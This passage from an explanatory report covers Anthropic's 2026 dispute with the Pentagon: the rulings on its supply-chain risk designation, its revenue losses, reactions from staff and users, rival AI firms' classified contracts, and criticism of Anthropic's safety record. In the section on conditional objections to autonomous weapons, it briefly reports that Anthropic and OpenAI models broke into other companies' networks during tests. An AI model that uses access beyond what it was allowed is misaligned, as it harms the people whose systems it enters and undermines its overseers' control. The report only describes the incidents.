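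Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment, which generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. The government took away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work in two social media posts, and Anthropic saw the reasoning behind the designation only after it had sued. Lin thought this mattered because the reasoning contained a mistake that Anthropic could have corrected. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, which it has no means of doing. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, then left it out of another a week later. By the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access to the model wasn't its "true concern".

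Lin found that the designation also broke the 2011 law. She concluded that Congress wrote the law to deal with covert sabotage, not with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, and she saw no sign that he had. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page assessment on the first business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

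Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no constitutional power to issue his order, because its lawyers had barely argued the point. Lin ruled against the agencies that carried out the order, finding that it was a reprisal imposed without due process. Her decision therefore leaves open whether a president could tell every agency to drop a supplier for a better reason.

### The Pentagon's defense and its freedom to buy elsewhere

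By the end of the case, the government mainly argued that nobody can see inside an AI model. It said Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to follow its own "moral and policy judgments" without telling the Pentagon, whose tests might not reveal the change. This worry is more serious than the imaginary off switch, because Anthropic itself calls AI models unpredictable and openly trains Claude to follow a set of values. The government also argued that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security, and that its ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't keep Claude out of subcontractors' work.

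Lin replied that the same danger exists with other companies' models, as the government had conceded. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. Anthropic differed only in having lost the Pentagon's trust, and she found no articulable basis to believe that the company had tried to interfere with an operation or planned to. The government's behavior also suggested that it wasn't very afraid of sabotage. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defense. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it, according to news reports in the court record.

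Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic or stop officials from lawfully ending the company's contracts. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If Hegseth had only ended Anthropic's contracts and signed with OpenAI that night, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

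The appeals court's ruling differed from Lin's partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might commit sabotage. Under the 2018 law, the appeals court needed to find only a risk that "any person" might manipulate the product, and that description more easily fits a company that trains its own values into a model.

But the two courts also disagreed about what had happened. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. At least one of those refusals happened when the CDC used the commercial version, which is weak evidence about the version the Pentagon used. He also relied on a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin had pointed to Dario Amodei's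 assurance that he didn't object.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin's finding was mainly about Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon, so the two conclusions don't address quite the same question. The majority also found that Anthropic received adequate notice. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon delay notice in urgent national security cases, and the majority thought the company had a fair chance to object afterwards. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it didn't receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

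The majority's reading of the statute is plausible because the wording is so broad, but that breadth also worries other suppliers. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling stretches the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might trigger it.

### The position in early December

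On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Full appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Morse wrote on 20 November, and no decision had been reported by early December.

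The designation under the 2018 law appears to remain in force in the meantime. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel had postponed the effect of its September decision, but this probably makes little practical difference because the court never suspended the designation itself.

In California, the government was expected to fight Lin's August ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). As of early December, there were no reports on whether it had appealed. Its earlier appeal of the March injunction was on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, which could side with Lin if either appeal goes ahead. The Supreme Court might then have to settle the disagreement.

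### The cost in money

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, but the Pentagon hadn't promised to spend that much. Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon formally canceled the agreement. Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government, which was in a better position to know, told Lin months later that it hadn't yet terminated the company's federal contracts. But in early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and the surviving designation still lets the Pentagon exclude them. The agreement may therefore be worth very little, even if it is still formally in force.

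Anthropic feared losing much more revenue from its other customers than from the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. It told Lin that if all the measures stood, its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic had begun losing business before the March injunction. One partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defense. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some members would have to redesign products that used Claude.

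Anthropic made the estimate of billions while seeking an injunction, so it had every reason to assume the worst. The government didn't rebut the figure but noted that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. That was sound legally, since she had to consider what would happen if the measures returned. The growth matters more for judging what refusing has cost so far, and the dispute also brought Anthropic new customers. Its losses from the blacklisting were probably small next to its gains that year, although nobody can say how much faster it would have grown otherwise.

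The Pentagon dispute was still a risk to Anthropic in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public and listed the dispute among its risk factors, the warnings companies give investors about threats to their business. Companies list many such threats because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expected losses. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came from a separate dispute, so any losses from them aren't part of the cost of refusing.

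### What the rulings mean for OpenAI

OpenAI wasn't a defendant in either case, and Lin's ruling mentions it only when describing Dario Amodei's leaked memo. She made no finding about OpenAI's contract or motives. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, but the Pentagon was free to replace Anthropic, so her ruling gives no reason to think OpenAI broke the law by taking the work.

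OpenAI could still have acted opportunistically, since it can be legal to take advantage of someone else's unlawful act. Altman signed six months before Lin ruled, so he couldn't have known how a court would judge the blacklisting, but he had argued against the designation before he signed.

One of Lin's observations helps OpenAI a little. She thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have "quietly made a deal with Anthropic after meting out its public punishment". Michael was still sending Anthropic draft terms on 4 March, five days after OpenAI signed, so OpenAI's deal evidently didn't end the talks, though it may have weakened Anthropic's bargaining position.

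The Washington ruling could cause OpenAI more trouble. The majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions, and the times they had blocked government users' requests, as evidence of a supply-chain risk. OpenAI relies mainly on similar filters and trained refusals to prevent misuse of its own models. The majority had other reasons, including Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, so the ruling doesn't make every safeguard grounds for a blacklisting. But if OpenAI's filters block something the Pentagon considers lawful and important, Hegseth could cite the decision against OpenAI, which gives the company a reason to keep those filters loose.

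## How did employees, users and other AI companies respond?

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic's limits, and enough people downloaded Claude that it overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. By 1 May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other AI companies that accepted its standard of lawful use, and none is known to have kept limits as strict as Anthropic's.

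### Employees

The largest protest began before OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. By Thursday 26 February, staff at Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The organizers said they verified signatures and had no ties to any AI company, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

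More than 200 people had signed the letter by that evening. Gizmodo reported that 96 OpenAI employees had signed before the company announced its deal. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signers by 10 March, and most of those whose employer is known worked at Google. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 96 signers were at least about 1% of its staff. That is a small minority, though some people who agreed with the letter were probably reluctant to sign.

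The signers objected to two uses of AI that OpenAI says its contract excludes, so someone could have signed the letter on Thursday and been satisfied with the deal on Saturday. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure opposition to the contract. But the letter did clearly warn OpenAI's leaders, a day before they signed the contract, that the Pentagon was using each company's fear of its rivals as leverage.

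More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Many OpenAI employees, including vice presidents and department heads, asked the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation. Altman also opposed the designation, which made the request easier for OpenAI's managers to support. In March, Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

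Some OpenAI staff criticized the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on 2 March, "i personally don't think this deal was worth it," but also said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety, wanted "independent legal counsel" to examine the new wording that Altman announced that night. Another employee told CNN that many colleagues saw a need to support the government in its competition with China but felt OpenAI had rushed an important contract.

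The staff didn't all agree. A speaker quoted in Briefly's collection of reactions, *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying about the company's*, thought OpenAI's contract quite likely "gives more guarantees" against the two uses than Anthropic ever had, but admitted to not knowing everything in Anthropic's earlier contract.

One resignation is clearly tied to the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024 to work on hardware, announced on 7 March that she was leaving. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). She expressed "deep respect" for Altman and didn't accuse him of acting for gain. Her main complaint was that the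 deal was rushed, which he had conceded five days earlier.

Many headlines made her sound more senior than she was. The Decoder (2026) corrected its story to say that other people ran the robotics and consumer hardware divisions, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) listed her as a member of technical staff.

Max Schwarzer, OpenAI's vice president of research, left for Anthropic in the same period, but calling his move a protest would be a guess. In the part of his announcement quoted in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he wrote about returning to hands-on research and supporting friends at Anthropic "at this important time", but didn't mention the Pentagon.

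These reactions are good evidence of how the deal looked to people who knew OpenAI well, but much weaker evidence of why Altman signed it, because the critics were mostly reacting to the announcement and the published clauses, as outsiders were. The protest may have had more influence on what OpenAI did next. Palazzolo's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* describes the company as on the defensive that Monday as staff complained and users deleted the app, and by the evening it had amended the contract.

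### Users

The best figures on users come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. On Saturday 28 February, the day after the signing, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). From then until 3 March, removals averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. Claude became the top app in Apple's US store that Saturday, and on Monday 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

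| US app, change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

These changes are large partly because Claude's app had a small audience, while ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose by 3 percent on the Monday. Even in the United States, its daily users that Sunday were only 2 percent below their level on 23 February. Lee gives percentages but no totals for app removals, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

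Claude had also been rising in Apple's App Store rankings before the break with the Pentagon. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had passed most of the apps above it by 22 February, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic had recently added a feature for importing memories, which made it easier to switch from another chatbot. The dispute probably explains the final jump to first place, but not the whole rise.

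Some of the new users paid for subscriptions. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on the Friday and another 25 percent on the Saturday, to 60 percent above Thursday's level. Lee gives no dollar amounts and no equivalent figure for ChatGPT.

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, so they show a surge lasting several days but not how many people stayed with Claude or went back to ChatGPT. ChatGPT remained far ahead despite the protest. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 250.5 million people a day.

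The surge makes it hard to describe Anthropic's refusal purely as a sacrifice. Anthropic gave up an agreement worth at most $200 million and got a great deal of favorable publicity, which Emil Michael suspected it of wanting. But the refusal could still have been a real risk taken on principle. When Dario Amodei refused on 26 February, the Pentagon's threat was definite, and Anthropic could at best hope for new customers. Anthropic also earns most of its money from businesses, and the blacklisting was worrying many of them.

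OpenAI's lost users don't settle anything about Altman's motives either, since he had expected the deal to look bad for a while.

### Other AI companies

Elon Musk's xAI was the first AI company to agree that the Pentagon could use its technology for any lawful purpose in classified work. A defense official confirmed the agreement to Axios on 23 February (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). One of Axios' sources said that the Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but that the two were "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI signed a deal four days later.

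Google followed on 27 April by extending an existing contract to classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on its secret and most highly classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

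| Company | Date | Limits known from reports or published terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Confirmed 23 February | None published |
| OpenAI | Signed 27 February, amended 2 March | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data; OpenAI says it controls its own filters |
| Google | Signed 27 April | Surveillance and weapons language that experts consider unenforceable; Google must adjust its filters on request |
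| Nvidia | Announced 1 May | None beyond US law and the Constitution |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, Oracle | Announced 1 May | None published |

Google's contract comes closest to repeating Anthropic's two restrictions, but in much softer language. According to PYMNTS, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" expresses an expectation, whereas a lawyer drafting a ban would normally write "shall not". The phrase about human oversight might also apply to surveillance, in which case properly supervised mass surveillance would be acceptable.

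In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance and that Google's didn't. He also thought Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published less of its contract and that other clauses could undermine the good ones.

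Nvidia apparently conceded even more. It agreed not to impose any usage policy stricter than US law, and its terms cover the development of autonomous weapons, according to a person familiar with the agreement cited in a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. The Pentagon promised Nvidia that it would respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights, which it is already required to do.

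One of the companies got language calling for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026). The source didn't say which company. Oversight can be a much weaker requirement than Anthropic's condition that a person decide whether to attack, since someone can oversee a drone swarm without approving any of its targets.

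Companies can also set limits by turning down some projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. OpenAI limited its role in a Pentagon drone contest to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. These choices keep a company's engineers away from such work, but they don't stop the Pentagon from later using a general model for something similar.

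Google's staff objected, as OpenAI's staff had. Close to 600 signed a letter against the deal when it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called it "shameful". Google went ahead with the deal and told staff it was proud to work with the military. In 2018, a similar staff protest had led the company to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and tighter control of internal discussion had since weakened their influence.

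### Ordinary terms, or a warning that worked

By May, OpenAI could reasonably argue that its terms were ordinary. Most of what is known about Google's and Nvidia's contracts suggests that OpenAI's were stricter, which weakens any claim that OpenAI undercut the whole industry to get the work. But not all eight companies the Pentagon announced are good comparisons. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as "infrastructure companies", Reflection had not yet released a model publicly, and some of the eight were still finalizing details at the time of the announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026).

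When Altman signed in February, only xAI had accepted the standard for classified work, and Google was still negotiating. If OpenAI had held out along with Anthropic and Google, the Pentagon would have had only one willing supplier. Instead, OpenAI helped make the terms standard. Two months later, a Google spokesperson defended Google's deal by saying that the company was part of a "broad consortium" and was using "industry-standard" terms, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

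Anthropic's punishment probably influenced other AI companies too. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that, a week before the blacklisting, an unnamed source acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. By the time Google signed, Judge Lin had blocked most of the government's measures, but the appeals court in Washington had left one designation in force. Nolan notes that Google could cite serious legal and business risks in refusing.

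Fear can't fully explain why these companies signed. xAI had agreed before the government punished anyone, and Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier, in February 2025. Amazon has worked with the military for more than a decade. The companies also had commercial reasons to sign, and some of their leaders may agree with the Pentagon that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI.

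In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept any lawful use (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms that it hadn't offered Anthropic in February. The answer would help settle whether Altman got "different" terms, as he said, or the same compromise that Anthropic had turned down.

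## Does Anthropic's own record support its criticism?

Anthropic's record mostly supports its criticism in the Pentagon dispute. It had its two restrictions in place before anyone was arguing about them, and it kept them despite having a fair idea of the consequences. Its wider record is more mixed. It began classified military work well before OpenAI did, and it dropped a well-known safety promise in the same month that it refused the Pentagon.

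### Anthropic's military work

Anthropic has been an eager military supplier. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published the day he refused the Pentagon's terms, that his company was the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks and the first to supply the National Laboratories. Four months earlier, Dario Amodei (2025) described in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* the Palantir partnership that put Claude on classified networks and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Altman says OpenAI was turning down classified deals in those years, which would make Anthropic the more willing of the two to do secret work for the military.

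The best evidence about the 2025 agreement is the more than 400 pages that The Intercept got by suing the government. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". As advisers, the companies would also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated scenarios with its staff, and forecast the risks of their own future models. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest.

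In their Pentagon contracts, Anthropic and three other companies agreed to refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and warfare at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on the limits the companies say they placed on the military. Her doubt is reasonable, but the phrase doesn't show that Anthropic broke its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. An autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that repairs a network, and Judge Lin found that the ban was in force when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic's contract. The government blacked out its descriptions of work added later, and Anthropic didn't answer questions about the contract, so outsiders can't check what it was building.

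The evidence about how the military has used Claude in operations varies in quality.

| Claim about Claude | Who says so | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The military used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations | Dario Amodei | On the record, and the Pentagon agrees that it relied on Claude |
| The military used it in the January raid in Venezuela | Emil Michael; Dario told the Pentagon he didn't object | Neither side disputes it, but their accounts don't describe what Claude did |
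| US Central Command used it in bombing Iran, including for "target identification" | The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Intercept | Press reporting, not an official disclosure |
| It played a part in an airstrike that hit Iranian schoolchildren | Nobody; Dario says he doesn't know | Unknown |

Claude's reported use in Iran came after Hegseth's ban, but it did not break Anthropic's terms if people approved the targets. It also did not go against Anthropic's wishes. Dario had promised on 26 February to keep Claude available for as long as the military needed it, and he repeated this after the formal designation, according to a summary on daily.dev.

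The airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg asked Dario whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in it, he said he did not know. That was probably true, because Anthropic can't see what military users type into Claude. But if Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude helped to select a school as a target, it also doesn't know whether the military has kept to Anthropic's two restrictions. Anthropic can fairly claim that it insisted on a promise, but it has much less basis for claiming that the promise changed what the military did.

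### A conditional objection to autonomous weapons

Anthropic opposes using today's AI models in fully autonomous weapons, but it doesn't oppose such weapons permanently. In his February statement, Dario Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to the unreliability of today's models and the lack of oversight. If reliability and oversight improved enough, Anthropic would presumably be willing to supply AI for weapons that choose their own targets.

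His objection to mass domestic surveillance is firmer. He called it "incompatible with democratic values", and a better model would only make such surveillance more effective. Anthropic's disagreement with OpenAI is therefore largely about timing and proof for weapons, but partly about what a government should be allowed to do for surveillance.

A conditional objection can be principled, as when an engineer refuses to certify a bridge until it is repaired. But the engineer would have a standard for the repairs to meet, and Dario's statement includes no such standard for weapons. Anthropic would also be judging a product it hopes to sell, which is the conflict of interest Khlaaf complained about.

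Events since February have supported the technical claim. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Models that do this are poorly suited to controlling weapons without supervision. But Anthropic was less ready to talk about unreliable models after these incidents than when it was refusing a customer. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and not as a sign of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of nine complaints about the company, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

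### Limits that predated the dispute

The best argument for Anthropic's consistency is that its restrictions predated the dispute. Dario Amodei wrote that the two uses had "never been included in our contracts" with the Pentagon. He is an interested party, but the court's account agrees with his, and the government didn't contest that history.

Hegseth gave a different account. In his post blacklisting Anthropic, which *Department of War* on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces, he accused the company of "duplicity" and wrote, "Our position has never wavered and will never waver." But his department had accepted the limits in July 2025. The Pentagon later changed its terms, as it was entitled to do, while Anthropic defended the existing ones.

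Over a longer period, Anthropic had moved a good deal too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that several companies that once banned military uses, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defense partnerships. Then, in the talks with Michael, Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions, keeping only two.

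That history can support either side. A company that concedes almost everything and then stops seems to have reached something it cares about. Michael would answer that a publicist would keep the same two restrictions, because they cover the uses that frighten the public most. His emails with Dario somewhat support the first reading, because Dario was explaining the same guardrails privately in January, before the public fight began.

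Anthropic also knew the risks of refusing, because Hegseth had spelled out his threats two days before Dario refused. Some of Anthropic's own investors thought the fight was a mistake. They complained that Dario wouldn't listen even to experienced technology executives about serious threats such as the clash with the Pentagon, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. These investors are anonymous, but their complaint is useful evidence that the refusal wasn't a clever way to win customers, since people with money in the company might have been expected to see the point of that. Anthropic also held to its terms afterwards. DW reported that when the Pentagon signed up Anthropic's rivals for classified networks in May, it left Anthropic out because of the same dispute.

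Besides refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Dario Amodei said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is the company's own figure, and the decision also suited its campaign for tighter export controls on chips. If the figure is roughly right, though, Anthropic had already turned away more money than the Pentagon agreement could have paid.

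### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for developing and releasing more powerful models safely. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version without those unilateral commitments.

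Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, in comments published by the AI Now Institute. She had always had a low opinion of the policy, which she thought focused on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now. Critics who had valued the pledge to stop had more reason to feel let down. Such a pledge matters only if a company keeps it when stopping would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge during a fierce race with OpenAI and Google.

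In a public reply to Calvin in October, Dario defended the change as necessary for flexibility. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic's example pulls the industry toward safer practices, and that this is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A company that paused alone would fall behind and lose its influence. Anthropic has instead called for developers to slow down together. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that in June Anthropic asked for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The same issue covered Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones.

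Dario argues that somebody is going to build the most powerful AI, so it had better be a company that takes the risks seriously. Altman made a very similar case to his staff for supplying the military. Anyone who accepts this argument as a reason for Anthropic to drop a promise can't dismiss it as an excuse when OpenAI uses it to justify signing a contract.

Anthropic has a possible answer. If it paused development alone, its rivals would probably catch up within months and the world would be little safer. But when it alone refused the Pentagon, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified networks, so that refusal mattered. On this view, Anthropic is giving up unilateral promises that achieve nothing and keeping those that might work. The policy is coherent but less inspiring than keeping promises regardless of what competitors do, and it leaves Anthropic to decide which promises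 still work.

Calvin's other complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the heavy use of Claude to speed up Anthropic's own AI research. Dario called those ordinary business. He conceded that the letter to Congress and some other episodes could have been handled better, and answered with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. It included:

- the clash with the Pentagon
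- support for SB 53, a California AI safety law
- strict filters against biological weapons work
- a delay in releasing Mythos
- a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund

He wrote that these "far outweigh the list you've made". Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees that the costs were substantial, although he thinks other legitimate considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

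Dario also pointed out that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive behind each item. He is right, and the same is true of everything Altman did in February. Dario was asking critics to judge Anthropic by its overall record and to forgive some mistakes, but his sister's question about OpenAI concerned a single deal, signed in a week when OpenAI was under great pressure.

### "Not a safe AI company"

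*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the harshest public attack on Anthropic's reputation, came out on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

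The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The total means less than the prominent names, because the website invites any visitor to sign.

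The organizers made three more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it weakened its scaling policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is accurate, though the statement's word "quietly" is unfair, since the change made the news at the time.

The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a pending bill in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it would override so much state law that passing nothing might be as good. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had been promoting for months into legal language, and that it left out some of what Anthropic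 eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) wasn't satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for. Dario says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, but a company that does this can still push for a more convenient law elsewhere.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly, but Dario's October reply addresses many of the same points. He also wrote there that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

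The statement bears only indirectly on Daniela Amodei's question. It doesn't mention the Pentagon, and it doesn't defend OpenAI, because its introduction says that "Anthropic and its rivals" are all racing toward superintelligence. It singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one. The signers want very different things. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, is unlikely to have signed because he regretted the loss of the promise to pause, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

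Still, the complaint about branding is relevant, because Amodei's question gets some of its force from Anthropic's reputation. Listeners who think of Anthropic as the careful company will be quicker to suspect OpenAI. But that reputation isn't a reliable guide on every point. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, OpenAI led the section on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. (Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the November statement.) Some of the people who helped build Anthropic's reputation have also turned against the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement it came from.

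### The share sale

Amodei's remark reached the public while Anthropic was preparing the largest initial share sale in history. The order of events was:

- 1 June: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale
- 2 October: the press reports on its prospectus
- 14 October: *The Builders* launches
- 26 October: Anthropic files publicly
- 19 November: its shares begin trading, in a sale that raises more than $81 billion and values the company at $1.5 trillion

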